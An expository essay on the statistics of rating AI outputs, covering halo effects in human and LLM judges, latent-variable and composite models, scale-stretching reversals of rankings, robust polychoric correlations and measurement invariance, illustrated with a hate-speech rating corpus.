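A one-factor model assumes that quality causes the ratings. Methodologists call such a model reflective, because the ratings reflect something that exists apart from them. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* illustrates this with a set of mediocre thermometers. Their readings rise and fall together because the temperature drives them all, so a factor analysis of the readings recovers the temperature. In a formative model, by contrast, the parts make up the whole. An economic index, for example, summarises an economy, but a change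 in the index doesn't cause the changes in its parts.

Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, sets out the equations. With one latent variable, they are

reflective: yⱼ = λⱼη + εⱼ

formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + ζ

composite: c = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃.

In the reflective model, quality η produces each rating yⱼ, with some error. In the formative model, attributes such as accuracy, clarity and tone produce quality, and ζ stands for whatever the list leaves out. A composite has no ζ, because the weights define it completely. Removing tone from a reflective scale loses one noisy measurement of quality, but if tone is part of what quality means, removing it changes what is being measured.

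The distinction matters most when attributes are weakly correlated. Suppose ratings of clarity and tone have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of only 0.1 with ratings of accuracy. The method used earlier for three graders also works for three questions. Accuracy's squared loading is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 0.017, so its loading is 0.13, while clarity and tone both have loadings of 0.77. With weights proportional to λ/(1 − λ²), clarity then counts almost 15 times as much as accuracy. These weights suit the model's purpose, since accuracy ratings provide little information about whatever clarity and tone share. But the resulting quality score barely reflects whether the answers are true, which would alarm a developer of a medical chatbot.

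In a medical example, *Satisfaction with quality of ICU care for patients and families* analysed a questionnaire with the usual reflective model and then called this an important misspecification. Most of the questions covered aspects of care that contribute to satisfaction, so there was no reason to expect the answers to all rise and fall together.

If quality is a composite, somebody has to choose its parts and weights. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat" for this reason. One can estimate the weights instead, but according to the intensive care study, this requires at least two further variables that the construct affects. For a chatbot, these might be whether users finish their task and whether they come back. A developer who cared about different outcomes would then need different weights.

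The common-cause model could fit AI outputs that come from several systems. A more capable system may well write answers that are more accurate, clearer and better in tone, which makes its capability a real common cause. Capability hardly varies among answers from one system, so the same three attributes could be nearly unrelated there. Kruasom similarly argues that one label can call for different models when its purpose changes. A score for comparing systems and a score for choosing between two drafts may both be called "quality" but measure different things.

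Even if the ratings share a real common cause, that cause might not be what matters in use. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (2020) points out that individual indicators can have effects that do not pass through the latent variable. For example, if only accuracy determines whether a user's program runs, two answers with the same quality score but different accuracy can have very different consequences.

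### Halo and the limits of model fit

A one-factor model can fit ratings very well even when their only common cause is the grader's overall impression, so a good fit does not show that the outputs have a single underlying quality. This can happen through the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the usual definition, the influence of an overall evaluation on the evaluation of individual attributes. For example, a grader who likes an answer's neat layout may also rate it higher for accuracy.

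Suppose an answer's true accuracy, clarity, tone and completeness are unrelated, and a grader's rating on criterion j is

xⱼ = 0.7g + 0.71aⱼ.

Here aⱼ is the answer's true level on that criterion and g is the grader's general impression, which we assume comes from the layout alone. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Any two of the grader's ratings then have a correlation of 0.7², or 0.49, because they share g. Because all six correlations are equal, the data pass the earlier test for four measures, which requires products of correlations to match. A one-factor model fits perfectly and gives every criterion a loading of 0.7. Its latent score estimates g, the grader's impression of the layout.

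Using several graders helps if their impressions are independent. Averaging each criterion over ten such graders would cut the correlation between criteria from 0.49 to 0.09. If all ten share the same impression, for example because they like the same layout, the correlation stays at 0.49. In a related check, psychologists test whether the general factor in one person's ratings agrees with the general factor in someone else's. *On the psychometric properties and genomic etiology of the general factor* cites a checklist of children's problems on which total scores from the children, their parents and their teachers had an average correlation of 0.54. Biases unique to each rater could not explain a correlation that high, but the paper acknowledges that some of the agreement could come from shared bias, for example when parents discuss a child with each other.

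Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove a more general result for ratings with two categories. Code each pass as +1 and each fail as −1, and let t be the total. In a simple model where marks influence one another directly, the probability of a set of marks contains the factor exp(t²), which is large when most of the marks agree. A standard integral rewrites this factor as

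exp(t²) = (1/√π) ∫ exp(2tθ − θ²) dθ.

For any fixed θ, exp(2tθ) splits into a separate factor for each mark, so the marks are independent given θ. This is a Rasch model, with θ as the hidden common cause of the marks. The model with a hidden quality and the model without one give every possible set of marks the same probability.

Kruis and Maris add a third explanation that gives the same probabilities, in which unrelated attributes become correlated because of how someone selected the cases. This could happen if a developer collected only answers that had provoked a strong reaction, since those would tend to be good in most respects or bad in most. Kruis and Maris also extend the equivalence to models with several latent variables. Researchers can't tell the explanations apart by collecting a larger sample of the same kind.

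Experiments can test for a halo effect because they change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had an LLM assess business models and added a line to the prompt saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed the business model. The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points. An experienced investor's support may be real evidence that a business model is good, so this isn't a perfect test of halo. A cleaner test for chatbot answers would be to make the tone ruder without changing the facts, then see whether the accuracy ratings fall.

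Changing the grading procedure is another option. Sunkavalli had LLM judges score essays on five competencies and measured halo as the correlation left between the competencies after a many-facet Rasch model accounted for essay quality and judge severity. Median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six cheaper judges scored each competency in a separate call instead of all five at once. The essays were the same, so the drop must have come from the procedure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason.

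It is unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but it used different essays and criteria for the judges and the people. With the same essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The human raters' halo figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the LLM judges. Halo figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

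### Replies that keep more than one number

Defenders of latent-variable models can accept much of this and still keep the models. The obvious change is to add dimensions. With two of them, a grader's impression on question j becomes

y*ⱼ = λⱼ₁θ₁ + λⱼ₂θ₂ + eⱼ,

where θ₁ might be accuracy and θ₂ warmth. The cost is the single ranking, which again needs somebody to weight one dimension against the other. A second-order factor, which treats the dimensions themselves as effects of a general quality, brings back the single number, but it also brings back the common-cause assumption. *Teaching Software Metrology* (2024) discusses this structure for a bug-finding tool with scores for accuracy, efficiency and usability, and advises that separate dimensions are unnecessary when all their indicators are highly correlated.

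The data also don't determine what each dimension means. Unless the analyst fixes some loadings in advance, a suitably scaled sum and difference of θ₁ and θ₂ will fit exactly as well as the original pair. Adding dimensions doesn't remove halo effects either. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed GPT-4o's ratings of chatbot answers on five criteria and found three factors. Correctness, completeness and style all had loadings of about 0.8 on the factor it named "Quality", while conciseness loaded mainly on another. Either correct answers were usually stylish as well, or one quality affected GPT-4o's rating of the other.

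When the graders differ more than the criteria do, a model can give each group of graders its own scores. Formal tests of whether groups use a scale alike usually require the groups to be known in advance. If they aren't known, a mixture model can infer them from the ratings. Suppose the two groups in the length example are equally large, and each grader follows the group's preference in 80% of comparisons. After one vote for a long answer over a short one, the chance that the grader belongs to group 1 is 80%. After three such votes, it is 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98%.

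A mixture model therefore needs several ratings from each grader, and it gives the developer two rankings. The analyst also has to decide how many groups to allow, and people with mixed tastes may fit none of them. Some perspectivist models instead predict each grader's ratings separately, using methods from recommender systems such as matrix factorisation, which describes each grader and output by a few hidden traits. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) notes that LLMs asked to imitate individual annotators have had uneven results, and that researchers measure success in so many ways that their results are hard to compare.

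Cultural consensus theory provides a way to test whether people share a single standard. The anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and colleagues developed it for cases where the researcher knows neither the right answers nor which respondents know them. Agreement between respondents is used to estimate the answers, each respondent's knowledge, and the difficulty of each question. Researchers usually check that one factor explains far more of the agreement than any other, and that nobody has a negative loading on it. The graders in the length example would easily meet the first condition but fail the second, because half of them would have negative loadings.

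*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) builds on a later version of the model that allows several consensus answers, each shared by part of the population. These models can't measure quality independently of opinion. If most graders believe a common medical myth, the myth becomes the consensus, and the one doctor on the panel looks like the least competent grader.

The remaining option is to publish the whole distribution of ratings for each output. This requires no theory of quality, and it shows that graders are divided over the long answer but not the medium one. But it needs many ratings. If half of all graders would give an answer 1 star, the share of 1-star ratings in a panel of five has a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with 5 points in a panel of 100. The distribution also doesn't separate strict graders from those who disliked the answer, as a latent-variable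 model could. And if the form made graders choose one rating, even the full distribution omits the other ratings each grader would have accepted.

With small panels, a coarser summary is more realistic. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) sorts items into high, partial and low consensus before comparing LLM judges with people on three software tasks. For commit messages (short descriptions of code changes), which six people rated, consensus is high if all six ratings are equal, partial if the highest and lowest differ by one point, and low otherwise.

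An LLM judge assigns a probability to every rating it might give, so obtaining a distribution of ratings takes almost no extra computation. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the mean of this distribution worked better than the single most likely rating. Their result is a reason to keep the distribution until late in the analysis, though they eventually average it. The distribution also describes only one judge's uncertainty, which may be very different from the spread of opinion among users.

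A developer with the full distribution still needs a rule for choosing between answers. Suppose −2, +0.5 and +2 in the length example appear on the form as 1, 4 and 5 stars. A rule that rejects any answer that a quarter of graders rate 1 star leaves only the medium answer. A rule that picks the answer with the most 5-star ratings rejects the medium answer and leaves the other two tied.

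## Whether ordered ratings can fix the hidden scale

Even if the graders share one idea of quality, a latent score depends on the shape of the distribution of their impressions, which nobody can infer from the ratings. Most of the calculations so far have assumed a normal curve. Statisticians and economists have shown that, in theory, very little can be concluded without that assumption. How much this matters in practice depends on what the developer wants to claim.

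### One table, many correlations

The two graders, A and B, agreed on passing 200 of the 600 chatbot answers, agreed on failing 200 and disagreed on the other 200. Assuming that their impressions were normally distributed gave a correlation of 0.50 between them. Without that assumption, the same pass/fail marks are also consistent with correlations near 1 and near −1. If both graders' impressions of one answer they passed were a million units above the threshold, and all their other impressions were within one unit of it, the correlation would be almost exactly 1, because that one extreme point would dominate it. If the extreme answer were instead one that A passed and B failed, a million units above A's threshold and a million below B's, the correlation would be almost −1.

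Moss and Grønneberg (2022) prove in *Partial Identification of Latent Correlations with Ordinal Data* that if an analyst knows nothing about the distribution of either grader's impressions, any correlation strictly between −1 and 1 can fit a table of ratings. In partial identification, data narrow a quantity to a range but cannot fix its value. This is an extreme case, because the ratings don't narrow the correlation at all. Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because the result holds even if the analyst knows the exact proportions in every cell.

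Assuming that each grader's impressions follow a normal curve rules out absurd values a million units out. The ratings still can't determine the correlation between two graders, because two normal curves can be paired in odd ways. Suppose grader B has the same impression as grader A of every answer within one standard deviation of the average, and an impression equally far on the other side of the average for every other answer. B's impressions are also normal, and the graders agree perfectly on 68% of the answers, yet their correlation is −0.60. The polychoric correlation excludes such cases by assuming joint normality, meaning that the paired impressions form the tilted oval cloud described earlier. Once the thresholds are set, the correlation is the cloud's only unknown, so the ratings can determine it.

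Moss and Grønneberg derive the highest and lowest possible correlations when we know the distribution of each grader's impressions but not how those impressions depend on each other. For the 600 answers, with normal impressions, we can work out both limits by hand. The correlation is highest, at 0.97, if the 200 disputed answers were all borderline cases and the graders rank the answers within each cell of the table in the same order. It is lowest, at −0.73, if every disputed answer was among one grader's favourites and the other's least favourites, and the graders rank the answers within each cell in opposite orders. Assuming only that each grader's impressions are normal therefore allows any correlation between these limits, while assuming joint normality gives 0.50.

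A form with more categories has smaller cells, which leave less room for such rearrangements. Moss and Grønneberg calculated the range of possible correlations between two graders' impressions when the true correlation is 0.7 and the thresholds are modelled on real questionnaire answers. The range converges to the true value as the number of categories goes to infinity, but with ten categories it is still too wide to be informative. It barely narrows if we assume the relationship is symmetric, meaning that swapping the two graders would change nothing.

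Giving one grader a slider doesn't solve the problem either, even if we treat the slider scores as exact. Suppose the other grader passes half the answers, and the polyserial correlation between the pass/fail ratings and the slider scores is 0.50. If we assume that each grader's underlying scores are normally distributed, but not that they are jointly normal, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.84.

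Moss and Grønneberg also tried their method on real data from 2,236 people, who responded to 25 statements about their personality on a six-point scale. A test rejected joint normality at the 5% level for 287 of the 300 pairs of statements. When they assumed only that each statement's hidden variable was normal, they could not determine even the sign of most correlations. The method worked best on the statements about neuroticism, where most correlations were clearly positive.

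These limits are worst cases, and the lower one is hard to believe because two graders who share any idea of quality are unlikely to rank all the answers they both passed in opposite orders. A developer could check by asking the same graders to put a hundred of those answers in order. Moss and Grønneberg accept that further knowledge, such as that the impressions follow a factor model, would narrow the range. They consider their analysis less relevant to models like the graded response model, which usually specify the whole distribution in advance. But those models give a precise answer because the analyst chose the distribution, not because the ratings are more informative.

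### Which system has the higher mean

Developers usually care more about comparing systems than about how graders' ratings correlate. Liddell and Kruschke showed that average ratings can put two groups in the wrong order, and recommended comparing the groups' means on the hidden scale instead. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that these hidden means have the same weakness. Their argument was about happiness surveys, but it applies to any ordinal rating.

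Suppose impressions of system A's outputs have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and impressions of system B's outputs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds from the earlier star example, −1.5, −0.8, 0 and 1, would then give the following ratings.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0% | 2% | 32% | 60% | 5% | 3.69 |
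| System B | 7% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 16% | 3.38 |

A has the higher average rating and the higher hidden mean. If we replace every impression y* with exp(y*) and do the same to the thresholds, they become 0.22, 0.45, 1 and 2.72. Every output still gets the same number of stars, so we couldn't determine from any collection of ratings which scale is the real one. But on the new scale B has the higher mean, 1.65 against 1.38.

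The choice of exp(y*) isn't special. If impressions are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of exp(cy*) is

exp(cμ + c²σ²/2).

The variance term grows with the square of c, so it outweighs any difference in μ when c is large enough. In the example, B overtakes A once c exceeds 2 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.25), or 0.53. If the system with the higher mean were the less consistent one, the function −exp(−cy*) would reverse the ranking, because it stretches the bottom of the scale and squeezes the top.

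The order of the two systems is guaranteed to hold on every scale only when their standard deviations are equal, because one system then has a larger share of outputs above every level of quality. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) report in *Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* that Bond and Lang rejected equal variances for nine of the best-known findings in happiness research and reversed all nine.

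Some of these rescalings are much easier to accept than others. If the standard deviations in the example were 0.95 and 1, c would have to exceed 4.1, and each extra unit of quality would multiply an output's value by 60. Hardly anyone would defend such a scale. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, a c of 1 is enough, and each extra unit multiplies the value by 2.7. A programmer who generates 20 solutions and keeps the best might well value quality this way. In that case the reversal reflects a real difference between the systems, since A is more consistent and B is more often excellent.

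Plain averages have a similar problem. In 2017, Carsten Schröder and Shlomo Yitzhaki identified the conditions under which relabelling the categories can reverse a difference between groups or the sign of a regression coefficient. In the table, B would get the higher average if the step from 4 to 5 stars counted about four times as much as each of the other steps.

The stochastic dominance test that Schnuerch and colleagues recommend checks whether a difference in average ratings would keep its direction under relabelling, but it doesn't establish which hidden mean is higher. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, points out that one group's ratings can dominate another's even though its hidden mean is lower. For example, one system might get more 5-star ratings, while the other's few 5-star answers are far better but are still recorded as 5s.

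### Medians and other percentiles

Chen and colleagues propose comparing medians instead of means. If half of a system's outputs lie below some point on the hidden scale, the same half still lie below it after any stretching that keeps the order. In the example, A's median is 0.2 and B's is 0. After exponentiating, they are 1.22 and 1, so A's is still higher.

Many older results can be read as results about medians without refitting the models. A normal curve has the same mean and median, so a threshold model that assumes normal impressions estimates both. Chen and colleagues note that Bond and Lang's models, which allowed for unequal variances, agreed with the original nine findings before Bond and Lang applied any exponential transformation. All nine findings therefore hold as statements about medians.

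An analyst can sometimes tell from the ratings alone which system has the higher hidden median. If graders use the same thresholds for both systems, and one system's median rating is 4 stars while the other's is 3, the first has the higher hidden median whatever the shape of the hidden distributions. If both median ratings are 4 stars, the order depends on where the impressions lie between two thresholds, and the analyst needs a model to estimate that. Chen and colleagues developed an estimator that doesn't assume a normal or even a symmetric distribution, but it still needs a model of how the median depends on other variables, and it is hard to compute.

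Medians also leave out much of what a developer may care about. If two chatbots each get 5s on 60% of their ratings, both medians are in the top category, and a chatbot that fails badly one time in ten may look as good as one that never does. Stretching the scale doesn't change which chatbot is ahead at other percentiles either, so a developer can choose the percentile that fits the purpose. A is ahead at the 10th percentile, with −0.44 to B's −1.28, and B is ahead at the 90th, with 1.28 to A's 0.84. A simple version is to compare the share of outputs rated at least 4 stars, or the share rated only 1.

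The same problem arises when we score individual outputs, because the latent scores described earlier are averages over the levels of quality that an output might have, given its ratings. Suppose one output has many ratings, and its quality is centred on 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Another has few ratings, and its quality is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. These are the same curves as for the two systems, so exponentiating the scale would again reverse the order of the averages. Reporting the median of each output's curve avoids this.

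### How unequal the steps are in practice

The theorems show what could happen if the hidden scale were stretched in any way. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026) try to measure how much stretching is realistic. They score any spacing of the categories from 0 to 1 by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between categories by its largest possible value. A score of 0 means that all steps are equal, and 1 means that a single step covers the whole scale.

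In the main experiment, 1,127 people in the United States and Britain rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. They then placed a marker for each number on a line to show how far apart they had considered the numbers. The markers started in random positions so that an evenly spaced default wouldn't influence anyone. Participants who passed the attention and comprehension checks scored 0.17 on average, after adjustments for low effort and for people who said they had meant the steps to be equal. Markers left in random positions would have scored about 0.3. About 36% of these participants said they wanted equal steps, and few scored above 0.5.

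People may not know how they use a scale, so Kaiser and Lepinteur compared several other methods. In one, participants rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units, which shows how many centimetres each step covers. This gave a score of 0.14. The same method with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. In a different test, they told a random half of the participants to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with the other half's, which gave 0.12. The methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is good evidence that people use such scales with mildly unequal steps.

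Kaiser and Lepinteur then reproduced 73 economics papers on wellbeing, with 28,522 regression coefficients, and searched for the least uneven spacing that would change the sign of each one. About 60% of the coefficients change sign under some spacing. With a limit of 0.15 to 0.20, roughly what the experiments found, the share falls to 25%. Most of these coefficients belonged to control variables that the papers never printed. The ones that mattered to the papers' conclusions were more robust, and hardly any of those significant at the 5% level changed sign under a realistic spacing.

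By their formula, the least uneven spacing that makes system B's average equal to system A's has a score of 0.39, and its step from 4 to 5 stars takes up just over half the scale. That is about twice as uneven as people's typical use of a scale. A reversal like Bond and Lang's is possible, but it needs a scale that few people seem to use, so A's lead in the average is fairly safe.

A coefficient's statistical significance is less robust than its sign. About 85% of the coefficients with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their significance under some realistic spacing. When the p-value was below 0.001, 95% stayed significant at the 5% level under any spacing. So if a developer's new model beats the old one at p = 0.03, a different spacing of the stars could well make the result insignificant, but this is unlikely at p = 0.0001.

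Estimates of effect size are the most sensitive to assumptions about the spacing between rating steps. Kaiser and Lepinteur used American survey data to estimate how much extra income would make up for the lower wellbeing of someone who is unemployed. Assuming equal steps, the estimate was about $226,000 a year. With a non-linearity of 0.2, it could range from $186,000 to $312,000, even though the survey had 1.2 million responses. The same caution applies to a claim that one change to a chatbot improved its answers twice as much as another.

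Bond and Lang object that the steps between categories can be unequal and that impressions can vary within a category. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested the second point by measuring life satisfaction both in categories and continuously, and got nearly identical regression coefficients. This is reassuring for scales that people use across their whole range, but less so for a good chatbot whose ratings are mostly 5s, because most of the differences between its answers then fall within the top category.

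All of this evidence comes from people describing their own lives. Graders of AI outputs may space their star ratings differently, and LLM judges could behave in ways that no person would. A developer could adapt the height exercise by planting a known number of errors in each of several texts and asking graders to rate each text's accuracy. But graders might space their ratings of tone or helpfulness differently. Kaiser and Lepinteur make a comparable assumption when they use height to learn about life satisfaction, and they cite recent evidence that people use scales similarly across topics.

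### A few bad ratings

The normal model can also fail for only some ratings. A bored grader may click at random, and an LLM judge may misread the instructions and treat 1 as the best score. Welz and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of five-category ratings with a true correlation of 0.50 and replaced some of them with careless ones. Most careless pairs combined the highest rating on one scale with the lowest on the other.

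| Careless pairs | Polychoric, maximum likelihood | Polychoric, robust | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| 15% | −0.05 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| 20% | −0.17 | 0.44 | −0.13 |

Maximum likelihood is so sensitive because improbable pairs of ratings have a large effect on the log-likelihood. When two graders' impressions have a correlation of 0.50, a 5 from one and a 1 from the other should almost never occur together, so the logarithm of that pair's probability is a large negative number. Fifty such pairs in 1,000 reduce the log-likelihood so much that the program fits a lower correlation, which makes those pairs more probable.

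Welz and colleagues' robust estimator limits this penalty. It compares the observed share of ratings in each cell with the share the model predicts. A cell has its usual influence until its observed share exceeds 1.6 times the predicted share, after which its influence grows much more slowly. Without careless ratings, the estimator gives almost the same results as maximum likelihood. It is unsuitable for use with the two-step method described earlier, because careless ratings distort the row and column totals and therefore the thresholds.

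The simulation was a deliberately hard test, since nearly all the careless pairs biased the estimate in the same direction. In a second simulation, the careless pairs were spread across the table. Maximum likelihood was still noticeably biased, especially for stronger correlations, but the robust estimator was hardly affected.

Welz and colleagues also reanalysed 725 people's ratings of how well various adjectives described them. The ratings for "envious" and "not envious" should be almost perfectly opposed, but maximum likelihood put their correlation at only −0.62, while the robust estimate was −0.93. Most of the cells that fitted badly contained people who had agreed with both descriptions or rejected both, which looks like carelessness. We don't know the true correlation, but −0.93 is easier to believe.

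Opposite ratings of an AI output are harder to interpret. Two careful graders might give the satirical story mentioned earlier 5 stars and 1 star. The robust estimator would treat this pair as uninformative and produce a high estimate of agreement between the graders, even though their disagreement may be the most useful information in the data. The estimator is most useful for identifying ratings that don't fit, so that somebody can read those outputs before deciding whether to discount the ratings.

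The risk is greater when one of the graders uses a continuous scale. *Robust estimation of polyserial correlation coefficients* (Welz, 2026) shows that a single bad observation can make the maximum likelihood estimate arbitrarily wrong. A grader who types 7200 instead of 72 could cause this, although a slider that stops at 100 limits the harm. Welz's robust version gives less weight to observations that fit the model poorly, and can keep more than 98% of the precision of maximum likelihood when all the data are good.

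### Simulations and tests of normality

A robust estimator helps when most of the ratings fit the normal model, but it helps less when the impressions behind all of them are non-normal. Harshvardhan and Ranjan simulated that case with five categories and several shapes of hidden distribution. When the distributions were lopsided, flat or symmetric with heavy tails, the polychoric correlation was typically within about 0.01 of the true value. With a mixture of two normal curves with different centres and spreads, however, the estimate was too high by up to 0.10 when the true correlation was low and by about 0.05 when it was moderate.

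AI outputs could easily produce such a mixture. A chatbot might answer 70% of questions well and fail at the other 30%, perhaps because those need a tool it lacks. Even so, an error of 0.05 or 0.10 in a correlation would usually change the graders' weights only modestly.

Simulations like these can fail to test the effect of non-normality, depending on how researchers generate the non-normal variables. According to Welz and colleagues, statisticians long believed the polychoric correlation was robust because of simulations that used a popular method from 1983. Steffen Grønneberg and Njål Foldnes showed in 2019 that once variables generated this way were cut into categories, the resulting ratings were indistinguishable from ratings based on normal variables, so the simulations had in effect tested the normal case again. Later simulations that avoided this problem found large biases. Harshvardhan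 and Ranjan repeat a rule of thumb from a 2004 study by David Flora and Patrick Curran that moderate skew and moderately heavy tails do little harm, but Welz and colleagues list that study among those whose conclusions relied on the flawed method.

If graders' impressions are jointly normal and we bend each grader's scale, the thresholds bend with it, so the ratings and the polychoric estimate don't change. The only error comes from the bending's effect on the true correlation, which is often small. In Moss and Grønneberg's example, bending two normal variables into uniform ones lowers their correlation from 0.70 to 0.68. Stronger bending has a larger effect. Exponentiating both variables, as in Bond and Lang's argument, lowers the correlation from 0.70 to 0.59.

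Analysts can test for normality in real ratings with a likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether the observed cell shares differ from the polychoric model's predictions by more than chance would explain. With m₁ categories on one scale and m₂ on the other, the test has m₁m₂ − m₁ − m₂ degrees of freedom, which is the number of independent ways the table could differ from those predictions. A 5 × 5 table has 15 and a 3 × 3 table has three. A 2 × 2 pass/fail table has none, so the model always fits it.

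For the University of Virginia Library's table of 1,000 pairs, the test statistic is about 1.9 with three degrees of freedom, giving a p-value of about 0.6. The library simulated those impressions from a normal distribution, so the model should pass. With real ratings, a pass is weaker evidence that the impressions are normal, because many non-normal distributions produce exactly the same table as a normal one, and a small sample may contain too little information to reveal a departure. The model can also fail on a large sample because of a departure too small to matter.

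Harshvardhan and Ranjan's software runs this test automatically. If the ratings fail, it reports Kendall's tau instead, a measure based on how often the two graders put pairs of outputs in the same order. Tau doesn't depend on the spacing of the categories, so it is a safe way to describe the ratings. But it can't replace the polychoric correlation in the formulas for loadings because it is on a different scale. For two normal variables with a correlation of 0.50, tau is only 0.33, even before rounding into categories.

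Response times offer a way to learn where impressions fall within a rating category. Kaiser and Lepinteur describe a 2023 proposal by Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer, which relies on the finding that people decide faster when their impression is far from a threshold. A quick 5 would then suggest an answer well above the top threshold, and a slow 5 a borderline case. Bond and Lang showed that ratings alone lack this information. Response times would be harder to use for chatbot answers, because long answers take longer to read and bored graders also respond quickly. An LLM judge's response time is probably a poor guide to its impression, but the probabilities it assigns to neighbouring ratings might serve the same purpose.

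### What each kind of claim needs

A developer who knows which claim matters can choose the weakest assumptions that support it. The table assumes that graders use the same thresholds for everything they compare.

| Claim | What is enough to support it | What can overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| A's median output is better than B's | median ratings in different categories, or a model of the distribution if they are in the same one | a wrong model, when both medians are in the same category |
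| A's average rating is higher under any labels | A has at least as large a share of ratings above every category | nothing, if the shares are accurate |
| A's hidden mean is higher | A has at least as many outputs above every level of the hidden scale, or the analyst can defend one particular scale | unequal spreads combined with strong stretching |
| A's lead over B is twice its lead over C | a known spacing of the scale | even mild stretching |
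| Two graders' impressions have a correlation of 0.5 | joint normality, or another fully specified joint distribution | careless ratings, mixtures of distributions, or strong stretching |

Experiments can support conclusions about the direction of an effect under weaker assumptions than these. Goff shows that if researchers randomly assign a treatment that moves everyone's hidden response in the same direction, the average rating reveals that direction even when people use different thresholds. For example, a developer could randomly assign each grader to the old or the new version of a chatbot. But if the new version improves some answers and worsens others, the average rating may rise even though average quality falls, because ratings change only when an impression crosses a threshold.

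## Whether graders mean the same thing by the same rating

The claims in the last table all depend on graders using the same thresholds for everything they compare. Analysts can relax this by giving each grader separate thresholds in the model, but they must then assume that each grader's thresholds stay the same across questions and types of output, and that all graders judge the same quality. These assumptions are part of measurement invariance, the condition that a rating relates to quality in the same way for every group of graders or outputs. Analysts can test for some failures of invariance, but they can't correct all of them statistically.

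### Shifts that a model can and can't remove

Suppose Gia and Hal rate equal numbers of a chatbot's coding and medical answers. They are equally strict with the coding answers, but Hal, who is a nurse, is one unit stricter with the medical ones. A many-facet Rasch model with one severity per grader would treat Hal as about half a unit stricter on both kinds of answers. It would therefore score a coding answer that only Hal rated about half a unit too high, and a medical answer that only he rated about half a unit too low.

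The usual remedy is to add an interaction term, μ, which adjusts a grader's severity for one question or one type of output:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ − μ.

Setting μ to 0.5 for Hal's medical ratings and −0.5 for Hal's coding ratings corrects both errors. To test invariance, the analyst estimates μ for each combination of grader and subject, divides it by its standard error, and checks whether the result is further from 0 than chance would explain. Exp(μ) is an odds ratio, so a difference of one unit in μ means that Gia's odds of giving a medical answer the higher of two adjacent ratings are 2.7 times Hal's.

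Suppose instead that Hal marks medical answers down by two units only if they lack a safety warning, as half of them do. Gia ignores warnings. Hal is still one unit stricter on average, so the analyst gets roughly the same μ. But subtracting it would over-correct Hal's ratings of answers with warnings and under-correct the rest, because the two graders are rating different things.

An analyst who noticed the pattern could add another interaction for missing warnings. But a model with a separate shift for each grader on each output would fit any set of ratings, and its θ would no longer describe anything the graders share.

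The test also can't detect a shift shared by all graders. If every grader were one unit stricter with medical answers, the ratings would be the same as if those answers were one unit worse. An interaction doesn't show which grader is right either, since Hal may be too strict or Gia too lenient.

### Ten questions about hateful comments

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is a good place to see these tests in full, although it contains comments written by people, not AI outputs. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes 50,070 comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, which 11,143 paid graders in the United States rated on ten questions. The questions run from mild to extreme, starting with the comment's sentiment and whether it is respectful, and going on to whether it dehumanises a group or calls for violence or genocide. The corpus also records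 which groups each comment targets and how the graders describe themselves.

Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) built the scale in *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*. Each grader received 26 comments, including six from a small common reference set. Each reference comment was rated 500 to 1,200 times, and most other comments about four times. The shared comments linked all the graders into one network, in which no two points were more than six steps apart.

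The latent score here is hatefulness, so a severe grader is less likely than others to call the same comment hateful. The difficulty of a question is how hateful a comment has to be before graders tend to say yes. The estimated difficulties rose from −2.62 for sentiment to 3.11 for genocide, in much the order Kennedy and colleagues had predicted. This is some evidence that the questions measure one thing, since the model doesn't force them into that order.

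The researchers also compared the actual ratings for each question with the model's predictions, using a mean-squared fit statistic. This statistic is 1 when the ratings vary around the predicted values as much as the model implies, higher when they vary more, and lower when they vary less. All ten questions had values between 0.85 and 1.19, within the usual limits of 0.7 and 1.3.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because Kennedy and colleagues had already changed the data to improve the fit. They merged rating categories and removed 32% of the graders, including some whose answers were too erratic or too uniform. They also removed graders with extreme severity, even though the model is supposed to correct for severity. Many of the excluded people were probably clicking carelessly, but anyone with a sincere, unusual idea of hate speech could have been removed too.

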